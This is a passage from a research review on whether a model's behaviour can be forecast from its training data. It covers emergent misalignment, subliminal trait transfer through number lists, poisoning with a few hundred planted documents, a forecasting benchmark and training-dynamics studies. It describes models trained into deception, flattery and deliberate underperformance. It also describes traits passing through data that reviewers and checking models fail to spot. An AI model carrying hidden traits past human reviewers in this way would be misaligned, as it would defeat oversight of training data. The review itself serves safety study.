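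Studies disagree somewhat about whether fine-tuning on ordinary human writing causes misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on answers from a chemistry forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found broad misalignment from human-written data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

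### Why do narrow faults spread?

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues attribute the effect to characters the model has already learned to imitate. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, and found a feature they call a "toxic persona". It was active in every misaligned model they examined. Increasing its activity in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and reducing it in the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

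On this account, training on bad advice makes the model act like the sort of character who would give it, and that character has other bad habits. The character comes from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that patterns of internal activity corresponding to personas form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after its later training. If this is right, nobody can predict the effect of a fine-tuning dataset just by reading it.

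Zhang and colleagues provide some direct evidence that a model's behaviour after fine-tuning depends on what the model was like beforehand. They recorded the model's internal activity on each test question before the harmful fine-tuning, and used this to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20–50% of the variation in alignment between questions.

Other researchers think the model responds to the intent implied by the data, or that the training process causes the behaviour. Domingues and colleagues point out that each explanation is based on experiments with different models, data and settings, so nobody has been able to test them against each other.

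Even an accurate forecast of a model's overall rate of misalignment may not show which behaviours will increase. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased. Standard tests can also appear to confirm a wrong forecast that a dataset is safe. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that mixing harmless examples into bad data can make a model look safe on ordinary prompts while it still misbehaves on prompts that resemble the bad data.

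### Preferences hidden in numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered what they call subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. The basic experiment has five steps:

1. Give a "teacher" model a preference, for example by instructing it to love pandas.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of numbers.
3. Remove any output that refers to the preference.
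4. Fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining numbers.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those it gave before.

The student names the teacher's animal more often, and it can also become more likely to name related animals, according to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026). *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the data. When asked to extend the list 195, 323, 338, an ordinary model wrote 355, 374, 393, while a panda-loving one wrote 343, 358, 373. Nobody could tell from these numbers which model loved pandas. Wang, Xu and colleagues also explained subliminal learning to GPT-4o and had it inspect such datasets for hidden preferences, but it failed to find them.

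Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. They proved that, under certain conditions, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights toward the teacher's.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this could work. Suppose its fondness for pandas is a, and the number it writes is a + b. The teacher starts with both weights at 0 and acquires its preference when a rises to 1, so it writes 1. A student that also starts with both weights at 0 is trained to write 1. The two weights affect the number equally, so training raises both to 0.5, and the student acquires half of the teacher's fondness for pandas. A student that starts with a = 0 and b = 1 already writes 1, so training doesn't change its weights and it doesn't acquire the preference.

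Later experiments showed that a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on number lists and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no added preference. The table shows how many students gave their teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any control did, and the typical increase among those students.

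| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

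The effect was far stronger when the teacher and student came from the same model. An outside researcher would therefore learn more from knowing which model wrote the data than from reading the numbers. The same dataset could also be almost harmless for one student but not for another.

The numbers contain a statistical trace of the preference. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number, then generated random numbers with the same frequencies. These lists, which had no meaningful order, still produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies of larger models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. A researcher could tell from the counts that the numbers were unusual, but not which preference they would produce.

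In another version of the experiment, the student wrote ordinary text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. The preference again passed to the student, although the researchers had screened the text for references to the animal. A complete copy of this text would leave out much of what the student learned from, because it wouldn't include the teacher's probabilities.

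A harmful influence can also be visible but very rare. A few hundred planted documents can be enough to implant a behaviour in a model pretrained on a huge dataset, and a summary of that dataset could easily miss them.

### Testing forecasts on thousands of cases

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how well misbehaviour can be predicted from fine-tuning data. Its benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, has over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour. A typical question is whether GPT-4.1 would flatter its users more after fine-tuning on a particular dataset of business advice. The forecaster answers with a probability.

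Each dataset has about 1,000 examples. There are three groups:

- Ten datasets each contain one kind of misbehaviour in one field, such as flattery in business advice or false confidence in finance. The researchers kept only examples that a checking model thought a safety reviewer would not flag.
- Six contain accurate questions and answers on subjects such as astronomy and law.
- Sixteen come from two public fine-tuning datasets of instructions and conversations. In most of them, bad examples make up 10%, 25% or 50% of the data, and the rest have none added.

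To find the correct answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models and asked them 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of misbehaviour, repeating each question 20 times. Each question had one bad option. In one flattery question, a user plans to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the bad option praises the idea. A behaviour counted as having emerged if the model chose the bad options significantly more often than before fine-tuning and the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning would normally cause in that model.

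The final test used the five most capable models and nine datasets, none of which the researchers had used to build their forecaster. It had 426 questions, and the behaviour emerged in 22% of them.

Chen, Lee and colleagues used two main measures of accuracy. AUROC measures how well a forecaster ranks cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the behaviour emerged received a higher probability than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the behaviour emerged and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If the behaviour emerged in about 22% of cases, someone who said 22% every time would have a Brier score of about 0.22 × 0.78 = 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.5.

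| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, predicting its own behaviour | 0.45 |
| Leading language models, asked directly | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open-weight model trained on the benchmark's other questions | 0.68 |
| Three leading models, shown how weaker models behaved after the same training | 0.72–0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals described below | 0.785 |
| A formula combining the four signals | 0.801 |

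Leading models forecast poorly when given 100 examples from the dataset and asked for a probability. Showing two of them more examples didn't help. The formula did best, with a Brier score of 0.134, about a fifth lower than the score from always predicting 22%. On a version of the test in which the behaviour emerged in half the cases, it was right 69.7% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals, ranked the cases almost as well as the formula, but its probabilities were less accurate than always predicting 22%, with a Brier score of 0.206.

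### What the four signals contribute

The formula uses four signals, all available before anyone fine-tunes the target model on the new dataset:

- **Base rate:** how often this kind of misbehaviour emerged in the earlier fine-tuning runs.
- **Coherence:** how consistently the dataset encourages this particular misbehaviour. One model reads 100–200 of the examples and writes a short report, and another uses the report and some raw examples to give a score.
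- **Spread:** the dataset's highest coherence score for any kind of misbehaviour. It reflects the finding that data encouraging one kind often produces others.
- **Starting tendency:** how often the target model already chooses the bad options.

Chen, Lee and colleagues combined these by logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.97 + 0.96 × base rate − 0.50 × coherence + 2.40 × spread − 0.19 × starting tendency.

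Each signal is measured in standard deviations from its average. When all four signals are average, p is 12%. If only the base rate is one standard deviation higher, p rises to 27%. If only coherence and spread are one standard deviation higher, p rises to 48%.

Coherence and spread are almost perfectly correlated, because spread is the highest of the coherence scores, so the formula can offset one against the other. The negative weight on coherence therefore doesn't mean that encouraging a behaviour makes it less likely. Leaving coherence out didn't make the forecasts worse.

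Removing both coherence and spread shows how much reading the data contributed. AUROC fell to 0.736, from 0.802 with only coherence removed, and the Brier score rose from 0.133 to 0.148. Much of the formula's advantage over a constant forecast therefore comes from knowing which behaviours are common and how the model behaved before.

Reading was most useful for comparing datasets on a given kind of misbehaviour, where it raised the average AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80. It made almost no difference to ranking the kinds of misbehaviour within a given dataset, where the AUROC was 0.84 either way. Reading therefore helps the formula identify dangerous datasets, but the formula's predictions of which behaviours are most likely to follow depend mainly on past cases. This is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know whether a model will flatter its users.

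The test is also small, because its 426 questions cover only 27 combinations of model and dataset. Across 200 other random splits of the data, AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. The forecaster clearly does better than chance, but its accuracy could be quite different on a new group of models and datasets.

### Removing the suspicious examples

If the forecaster correctly identifies what is wrong with a dataset, removing the examples it flags should reduce misbehaviour. Chen, Lee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset for fine-tuning chat models. Their procedure removed 244 conversations, and they compared this with removing 244 at random. The table shows how much more often the models chose bad options after fine-tuning, averaged over 15 kinds of misbehaviour.

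| Model | Nothing removed | Suspicious examples removed | Random examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 points | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Removing the suspicious examples worked better than removing random ones for the first two models, but worse for GPT-4.1. Most of the changes were very small. Random removal also doubled the increase for Qwen. The loss of those random examples can't easily explain this, so some of these differences may come from chance variation between training runs. When another model held conversations of up to 30 turns with the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1, removing the suspicious examples had no clear advantage over keeping all the data.

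A separate experiment shows how easily a reader who checks examples one at a time can miss bad ones. A quarter of a 1,000-example mixture was coding help in which the assistant deliberately performed below its ability. A language model that checked each example found only 2% of these, but it found 21% when given the forecaster's signals.

### Simulating the effect of training

Wang, Xu and colleagues look for signs of future behaviour in a model's internal activity on the data, instead of asking a model to interpret the text. They call the task Data2Behavior. Their method has three steps:

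1. Run the original model on each training example and record its internal activity at the last token, in every layer.
2. Average these records over the dataset. Call the average for one layer h.
3. Ask the original model the test questions, adding c × h to its activity in that layer, where c is a number that sets the strength of the effect. Count how often the behaviour appears in the answers.

Making the prediction doesn't change the model's weights, and it takes about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning. But the method requires access to the model's internal activity, so outsiders can't use it on closed models.

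The researchers tested the method on datasets designed to pass on a preference without mentioning it. The table shows how often one model, Qwen3-14B, named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

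The predictions for the panda and the UK were close. For Reagan, the method predicted a rise to 22%, which a developer might accept, but the actual model named Reagan almost every time. For New York, the prediction was in the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also made the preference for New York collapse to 0.8%, so something about the fine-tuning other than the hidden preference probably caused the drop. The method simulates the influence of the data's average content, not everything that training does to a model.

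The choice of c also makes the results harder to interpret. In one test with the Reagan data, the predicted rate was 15.6% with c = 1, 17.6% with c = 2 and zero with c = 3, when the model stopped writing coherent text. Wang, Xu and colleagues say in their main text that they tried values from 0 to 8 and selected "the best result". If this means the result closest to the known outcome, it isn't a forecast, because choosing it requires knowing the outcome. Their appendix gives a different rule that a researcher could apply before training, which is to use the largest value at which the model still writes coherently.

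The published results on safety fit the second description better. One dataset of harmless instructions raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 44.85%. The method predicted 46.9% with c = 1 and 52.1% with c = 2, and the researchers reported the second, less accurate prediction. But a rule that selects the strongest expression of a behaviour tends to predict increases, which may partly explain why it failed on New York.

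The researchers also treated changes below a threshold, which varied by model and task, as no change, so small false alarms on ordinary data would not appear in the main results. The hidden-preference datasets consisted entirely of examples from biased models, and Wang, Xu and colleagues expect prediction to be harder when such examples are mixed with ordinary ones.

### From a thousand examples to a trillion tokens

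Neither project made predictions from a full pretraining dataset or for reinforcement learning. AlignmentForecastBench used about 1,000 examples at a time, and the Reagan dataset had 8,747. A model that reads 200 examples sees a fifth of a 1,000-example dataset, but 200 documents would be almost none of the 1.26 billion in Olmo 3's pretraining data. If 300 planted documents were enough to implant a behaviour, a random sample of 200 would have about a 1 in 21,000 chance of including any of them. A search could find them more easily, but only if the researcher knew what to look for.

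The benchmark also measures behaviour by multiple choice. A model that picks the flattering reply from a list of four might not write one itself, and the conversations with GPT-4.1 suggest that results on one measure don't always carry over to the other. The forecaster can only consider behaviours that someone has already listed and measured in other models. Before 2025, few people would have asked whether training on insecure code would make a model recommend violence. Chen, Lee and colleagues suggest using the spread signal to predict whether a dataset will cause any misbehaviour at all, but they haven't yet tested this on kinds of misbehaviour left out when the forecaster was built.

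Both projects tested their predictions on models that their own researchers had fine-tuned. Chen, Lee and colleagues fixed their forecaster's design before scoring it on the final test, which guards against adjusting it to fit the answers. A stricter test would be to publish the forecasts before anyone trains the models. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes the original emergent misalignment evaluation as including 48 preregistered questions, but preregistering questions does not involve predicting the answers. Outside researchers could run the stricter test cheaply by publishing probabilities for several new datasets of 1,000 examples and then fine-tuning an open-weight model on each.

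## What besides the data decides how a model behaves?

Two developers could train on the same documents and get models that behave differently, because other training choices, such as the model's size and the learning rate, also affect behaviour. In reinforcement learning, these choices also affect the data, since the model writes much of it during training. After training, the instructions and tools the developer gives the model change its behaviour further.

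### Mixture, repetition and model size

Developers usually mix a small amount of dense material, such as encyclopedia articles, into a large amount of web text. As the share of dense material grows, the amount a model learns from it can jump abruptly, as Gu, Lyu and colleagues found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025). They invented biographies that gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, mixed them with web text, and trained Pythia models on 32 billion tokens. A model with 410 million weights recalled almost none of the details when biographies made up 30% of the mixture or less, but about 80% of them when the share was 40%.

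Below the threshold, more repetition hardly helped. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, a model with 70 million weights recalled almost nothing even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. With the same mixture, models below a certain size learned almost none of the biographies, while somewhat larger ones learned most of them.

Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A small model can't store everything, and when biographies are a small share of the data, it reduces its average loss more by using that capacity for web text. They confirmed by experiment that deleting some of the biographies at random can increase the total number that a model memorises, because each remaining one appears more often. An attribution method that gave every biography a small positive score would predict the opposite. The thresholds also limit the use of small models as stand-ins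 for larger ones, since a small model may learn nothing from material that a larger one would learn well. But the threshold share falls in a regular way as models grow, so a researcher could estimate it from the model's size.

The best number of passes over the training data also depends on the rest of the training recipe. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained models repeatedly on a limited pool of text to find the number of passes that gave the lowest loss on new text. Adjusting the recipe to suit repeated data raised that number from 20 to 32 for a model with 1.5 billion weights, and from 112 to 240 for one with 153 million.

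### Learning rate and the order of stages

The learning rate sets how far the training algorithm moves the weights at each step, and it can change which dataset looks best. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared six mixtures of web text that an automatic quality measure had rated higher or lower. At a high learning rate, the mixture with 70% higher-rated text appeared best. When each mixture was trained at its own best learning rate, an even split had a loss more than 0.05 lower. This gap was substantial, since the best and worst mixtures differed by just over 0.2. Runs at low learning rates ranked the mixtures correctly, so researchers can avoid the problem by using low rates in small test runs.

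The order in which a model sees its training data can have effects that don't show up until later in training. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 135 million weights on general web text, then music text, then chemistry text. In one experiment, every model saw the music text exactly once, but the researchers varied how much of it they moved from the second stage into pretraining. Models that saw all of it in the second stage predicted music text best immediately after that stage. After the chemistry stage, models that had seen some of the music text during pretraining did better, because they had forgotten less.

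The effect of a data type's share also depends on when the data is added. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) added code at different points in pretraining. Models benefited from a large share of code early on, but when the code was added after 105 billion tokens, a share of 80% gave much worse results than 10%. The schedule can matter even when the average share stays the same. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) mixed text from an earlier stage into reinforcement learning, at an average of 0.5% of the data. Stopping the mixing halfway gave better scores on code and science questions than keeping the share constant throughout, but worse predictions of general text.

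Experiments on timing need this kind of control. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) added safety data at different points in a 600-billion-token run, but models that received it earlier also received more of it. This makes the effect of timing hard to separate from the effect of quantity.

### The same preferences, three different results

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, provide a controlled example that concerns opinions instead of test scores. They wrote a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one reply that supports a position and one that opposes it, and marked the supportive reply as preferred. Then they trained the same fine-tuned Llama model, with 3 billion weights, on this data using three common algorithms:

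- PPO first trains a separate model to score replies, then uses reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.
- DPO works directly on the pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model.
- SimPO doesn't use the starting model for comparison, and almost stops changing the weights once the preferred reply leads by a fixed margin.

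The researchers asked each model 50 questions about immigration, five times each, and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer was supportive.

| Algorithm | Change in average probability of a supportive answer |
|---|---|
| DPO | +0.53 |
| SimPO | +0.15 |
| PPO | 0.00 |

Someone who read the dataset could have predicted the direction of the change, but not whether it would be large or absent. Knowing which algorithm was used wouldn't have been enough either, because PPO produced larger shifts when the researchers weakened its penalty.

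The data still mattered. When Bhatia and colleagues used two popular preference datasets instead of their own, all three algorithms changed the model's opinions very little. The preferred and rejected replies in those datasets take similar positions and differ mostly in style and length.

### Traces of data order

Developers usually shuffle the data within each stage, and the order leaves traces in the finished model. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compare a model to a palimpsest, a parchment scraped and written on again. Every example affects the weights, but later examples partly overwrite the effects of earlier ones. This agrees with the Hubble experiments, in which models had forgotten texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training.

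Kuditipudi and colleagues use these traces to test whether one model derives from another. Suppose a developer suspects that a company's chatbot is a modified copy of its own model. The test has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of passages from the developer's training data, and note when each one appeared.
2. Measure the log probability that the suspect model assigns to each passage.
3. Subtract the log probability from an unrelated model, because some passages are easier to predict than others.
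4. Calculate the rank correlation between the results and the order of the passages.

If the suspect model is unrelated, it can't reflect the order of someone else's shuffle, so the correlation will differ from zero only by chance. If it is a copy, it will tend to assign slightly higher probabilities to later passages.

The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. With n passages, chance alone produces correlations of around 1/√n. A correlation of 0.01 could therefore easily be chance with 10,000 passages, but with a million it would be ten times the usual chance variation.

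The researchers tested more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would have had at most a 1 in 100 million chance of producing such a strong correlation. Three of the weakest results came from models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their ability to predict ordinary text. Someone could therefore hide a copy with such fine-tuning, but would end up with a much worse model.

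Outsiders can also use the test to check data documentation. It strongly suggested that one widely studied Pythia model was trained on a dataset with duplicates, although its developers reported removing them. Anyone who tried to explain that model's behaviour by counting phrases in the documented dataset would have used the wrong counts. But the test requires the order of the training data, which few developers publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a reluctant developer could disclose the order for only part of the data, such as Wikipedia articles.

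These traces are of little use for predicting behaviour. Even a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only about 1% of the variation between passages, so knowing a passage's position barely helps predict whether the model will remember it. Measuring how much a different shuffle would change the model's behaviour is a separate task that requires training several models.

### When the model writes its own training data

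In reinforcement learning, a developer supplies tasks and a grader, the program or model that scores the answers. The model being trained learns from its own answers, so removing an early one could change all the later data.

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) demonstrates this with a learner that chooses twice between two options. To apply the example to flattery, suppose a model gives either a flattering reply or a candid one, and the grader rewards only flattery. The chance of flattery starts at 25%. The first reply happens to be flattering, and the reward raises the chance to 50%. With Rege's learning rule and an unchanged learning rate, a second flattering reply raises it to 63.4%, while a candid one gets no reward and leaves it at 50%.

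Suppose the model never learned from the first reply. The chance of flattery is still 25% when it writes the second one. A flattering second reply would raise the chance to 50%, and a candid one would leave it at 25%.

| | Chance that the second reply flatters | Final chance of flattery if it does | Final chance if it doesn't | Average final chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the first reply | 50% | 63.4% | 50% | 56.7% |
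| Didn't learn from it | 25% | 50% | 25% | 31.3% |

Removing the first lesson lowers the average final chance of flattery by 25.4 percentage points. A researcher with only the log would have to keep the second reply as recorded, and would estimate a drop of 13.4 points if that reply was flattering and 25 points if it was candid, or 19.2 on average. The log-based estimate is too small because, without the first lesson, the model would probably have written a different second reply.

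Rege proves that in other cases the estimate from the log can even have the wrong sign, so that a helpful example appears harmful. The error shrinks quickly as the learning rate falls, so an estimate from the log may be good enough when the learning rate is low.

Rege also shows that records can be sufficient if the model affects later data only through its own choices and the researcher knows its learning rule and how it chooses. The researcher can then give more weight to the recorded sequences that the altered model would have been more likely to produce. Training with fixed tasks and a fixed grader could meet these conditions, but one log records only one sequence. To find out what would have happened otherwise, an outsider needs an earlier checkpoint to write alternative answers, the tasks to give it, and the grader to score those answers.

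OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real case in which a model's habit came mainly from the grader. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional playful style called "Nerdy". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. The reward applied only when the Nerdy style was on, but mentions grew by nearly the same proportion when it was off.

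OpenAI believes the habit spread further because developers reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning data. It found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. An outsider who had that dataset and thought to search for goblins could have found them too, but wouldn't have found the reward that started the habit. The explanation is plausible, though it rests on the audit and on when mentions increased. OpenAI doesn't describe retraining a model without the reward.

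### What developers add after training

The goblins also show how much a model's answers depend on its instructions. The Nerdy style came with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's message. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. Someone who tested the same model without that prompt would have badly underestimated how often Nerdy users saw goblins mentioned.

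When GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins too often in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company added an instruction not to mention them. It also published a command that removes the instruction, so users can compare the model's behaviour with and without it. Outsiders can rarely run this comparison on a closed product, because they can't see or change its instructions.

System prompts, retrieved documents and tool results become part of the text that the model continues. If a search tool supplies a news article, the model can describe an event that happened after its training ended. It may also repeat an error from the article, even if that error appears nowhere in its training data. Anyone predicting a model's behaviour from its training data therefore needs to specify what other text the model will receive.

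Companies can change any of these additions, or the model itself, without announcing it. Researchers can check for such changes by asking the same questions at regular intervals, but they can't tell from a change in the answers whether the company altered the weights or the instructions.

### Explaining a model through its history

Naomi Saphra believes that researchers should explain models through their training, much as biologists explain organisms through evolution. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, she suggests that some structures in a finished model, such as the units in image classifiers that respond to a single category, may be vestiges of early training. Watching training can help identify the structures that matter, because a structure and the ability it supports should appear at about the same time. In one type of language model, she and her colleagues saw an internal structure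 form just before the model rapidly improved at difficult grammar.

Researchers who study finished models reasonably reply that they can test causes directly by editing a model's internal activity, as in work on the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. These tests don't require a record of how the feature developed. Saphra answers that such edits can mislead. If switching off one unit ruins a model's French, the unit may be specific to French, or it may interact with many other parts of the model.

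Evidence from timing has a similar weakness, since two things can appear together because something else caused both. Editing is more useful for controlling an existing model, and it works on any open-weight model. But it can't show whether different data would have produced the same feature, which a researcher needs to know to predict behaviour from data.

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, can help researchers find the cause of a behaviour by narrowing down when it appeared. Bhatia and colleagues saved checkpoints of a Llama model while fine-tuning it on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The average probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and came close to its peak within the first 9% of this stage. A researcher looking for the cause would therefore start with the fine-tuning data, where 72% of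 the sampled examples on such topics were neutral, rather than the preference data that came later. The researcher could also restart from the weights saved just before the change and repeat that stretch of training on altered data, using a fraction of the compute of a full run.

Testing each checkpoint can still miss important differences. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues trained models on music text until they stopped improving. The models then predicted that text almost equally well, however much of it they had seen during pretraining. But when they were trained further on chemistry, some forgot the music much faster than others. A researcher could have discovered this in advance only by training copies of the checkpoints further, which requires their weights, not just their test results.

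## How much do models trained on the same data differ?

A researcher who knows a model's training data and method still doesn't know the random choices made in a particular run. How much those choices matter depends on what the researcher wants to predict. When researchers repeat a run with new random choices, average test scores usually change little, but individual answers often change, and some skills appear in only some runs.

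### How small differences send two runs apart

Each training step moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss, and that direction depends on the current weights. Two runs that start from different random weights therefore move differently from the first step. The order of the data matters because each step starts from the result of the one before. In the toy model, whose single number starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example, the number ends at 4.5 if the examples are 10 and then 4, but at 6 if they are 4 and then 10. Rounding differences change the weights much less, but they can occur at every step.

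Another toy model shows how a tiny difference can grow. It has one weight, w, and its loss is (w² − 1)², which is zero when w is 1 or −1. Each training step subtracts a tenth of the slope of the loss. If w starts at 0.001, each early step multiplies it by about 1.4, and it ends at 1. If it starts at −0.001, it ends at −1. Once w is close to 1, the next steps undo a change of 0.002. Only a much larger change, one that took w just below zero, would send it to −1.

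Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found a similar pattern in real networks. Their experiment had four steps:

1. Train a network up to a chosen point.
2. Make two copies and slightly change the weights of one.
3. Train both copies to the end on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness removed.
4. Measure how different the finished networks are.

Any difference between the two copies at the end must come from the change in step 2. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send them to different solutions. Networks soon became stable to a change this small, but larger changes could still separate them.

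One of their measures is the loss barrier, or how far the loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. In the toy model, the loss is zero at 1 and at −1 but reaches 1 halfway, so the barrier is 1. A barrier near zero means both copies ended training in the same low-loss region. The toy model is only a rough guide, because in real networks neither the barrier nor the distance between the weights grew exponentially during training.

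Kwok and colleagues made training more stable by using wider or shallower networks and raising the learning rate more gradually at the start, but even combined, these measures didn't remove the early instability. Pretrained networks were far more stable than newly initialised ones, which suggests that chance matters less in fine-tuning. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

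Models with different weights can behave identically. If the toy model's answers depend only on w², it gives the same answers at w = 1 and w = −1. In a real network, swapping two units along with all their connections changes the list of weights but none of the answers. To find out whether two models behave differently, researchers therefore have to compare what they write.

### Average scores change little

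In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new Pythia models, nine at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. With the original models, there are ten runs per size. All runs used the same recipe and dataset of 300 billion tokens. Each new seed changed both the initial weights and the order of the data.

Whatever the seed, accuracy on multiple-choice tests improved mostly after the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and models of the same size generally finished with similar scores. The researchers looked for outliers on the four tests where every model beat guessing, counting any run more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. They found only two among the 50 runs. Both were models with 410 million weights, and they were the only runs with sudden jumps in the loss during training, called loss spikes.

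Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, but both were among the ten runs at the largest size. Someone who had trained only three of those ten models would have had a 47% chance of missing both outliers. Statistics of the weights also showed early signs of instability, so a developer might be able to spot such a run before it finishes.

Larger models also had fairly stable averages in two studies from 2026. In their work on word frequencies, Kim and colleagues trained models of about 1.3 billion and 3.3 billion weights, using three seeds for each selection of documents. Among the models trained on an educational web dataset, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.08–0.41 percentage points for the average of seven tests, and 0.27–1.37 points for the average of four others. Choosing documents that matched the vocabulary of the seven tests raised the first average by 2.7 points for the smaller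 models and 1.8 for the larger ones, compared with random selection. Chance is unlikely to explain this effect, which was several times larger than the variation between seeds.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model learns better from text if it first trains briefly on artificial sequences of brackets. The study trained 3-billion-weight models on 21 billion tokens of text, with and without the bracket training first, using three seeds for each version. The table shows scores averaged over checkpoints from the second half of training.

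| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, without brackets | 54.3 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Change with brackets | +1.9 | +1.9 | +1.7 |
| Grammar, without brackets | 79.7 | 80.2 | 81.3 |
| Change with brackets | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| Quantifiers (part of the grammar test), without brackets | 77.8 | 72.4 | 79.3 |
| Change with brackets | −8.7 | +3.9 | −0.3 |

The benefit to general ability hardly depended on the seed. A researcher who used only the first seed would have found that the brackets slightly harmed grammar, but with only the third seed would have found that they helped. The effect on quantifiers (words for amounts) varied much more between seeds.

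Some of this variation may depend on when the researchers tested the models. Yamaguchi and colleagues made 12 comparisons across different model sizes and datasets. In six of them, the brackets improved grammar according to either the last checkpoint or the average over the second half of training, but not both. Scores fluctuated within each run, so not all differences between seeds reflect lasting differences between models.

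### Individual answers differ more

Two models that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly could be right about the same 60, or could share as few as 20 correct answers. To compare the PolyPythias runs answer by answer, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which two models choose the same option, and c is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

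On two science tests, κ was about 0.5 at the end of training. If the models choose each of four options equally often, c is 0.25, and a κ of 0.5 means they choose the same option on 62.5% of questions. Agreement was higher, about 0.7, after only 1,000 steps, when the models were much less accurate.

Measures of gender bias also varied widely between seeds. The researchers suspect that this variation comes more from unreliable tests, some of them short or badly written, than from real differences between the models. If so, these tests can't show how much the seed affects bias.

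Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that different runs give to every possible next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two models p and q is

Σ p(t) log (p(t) / q(t)), summed over the tokens t.

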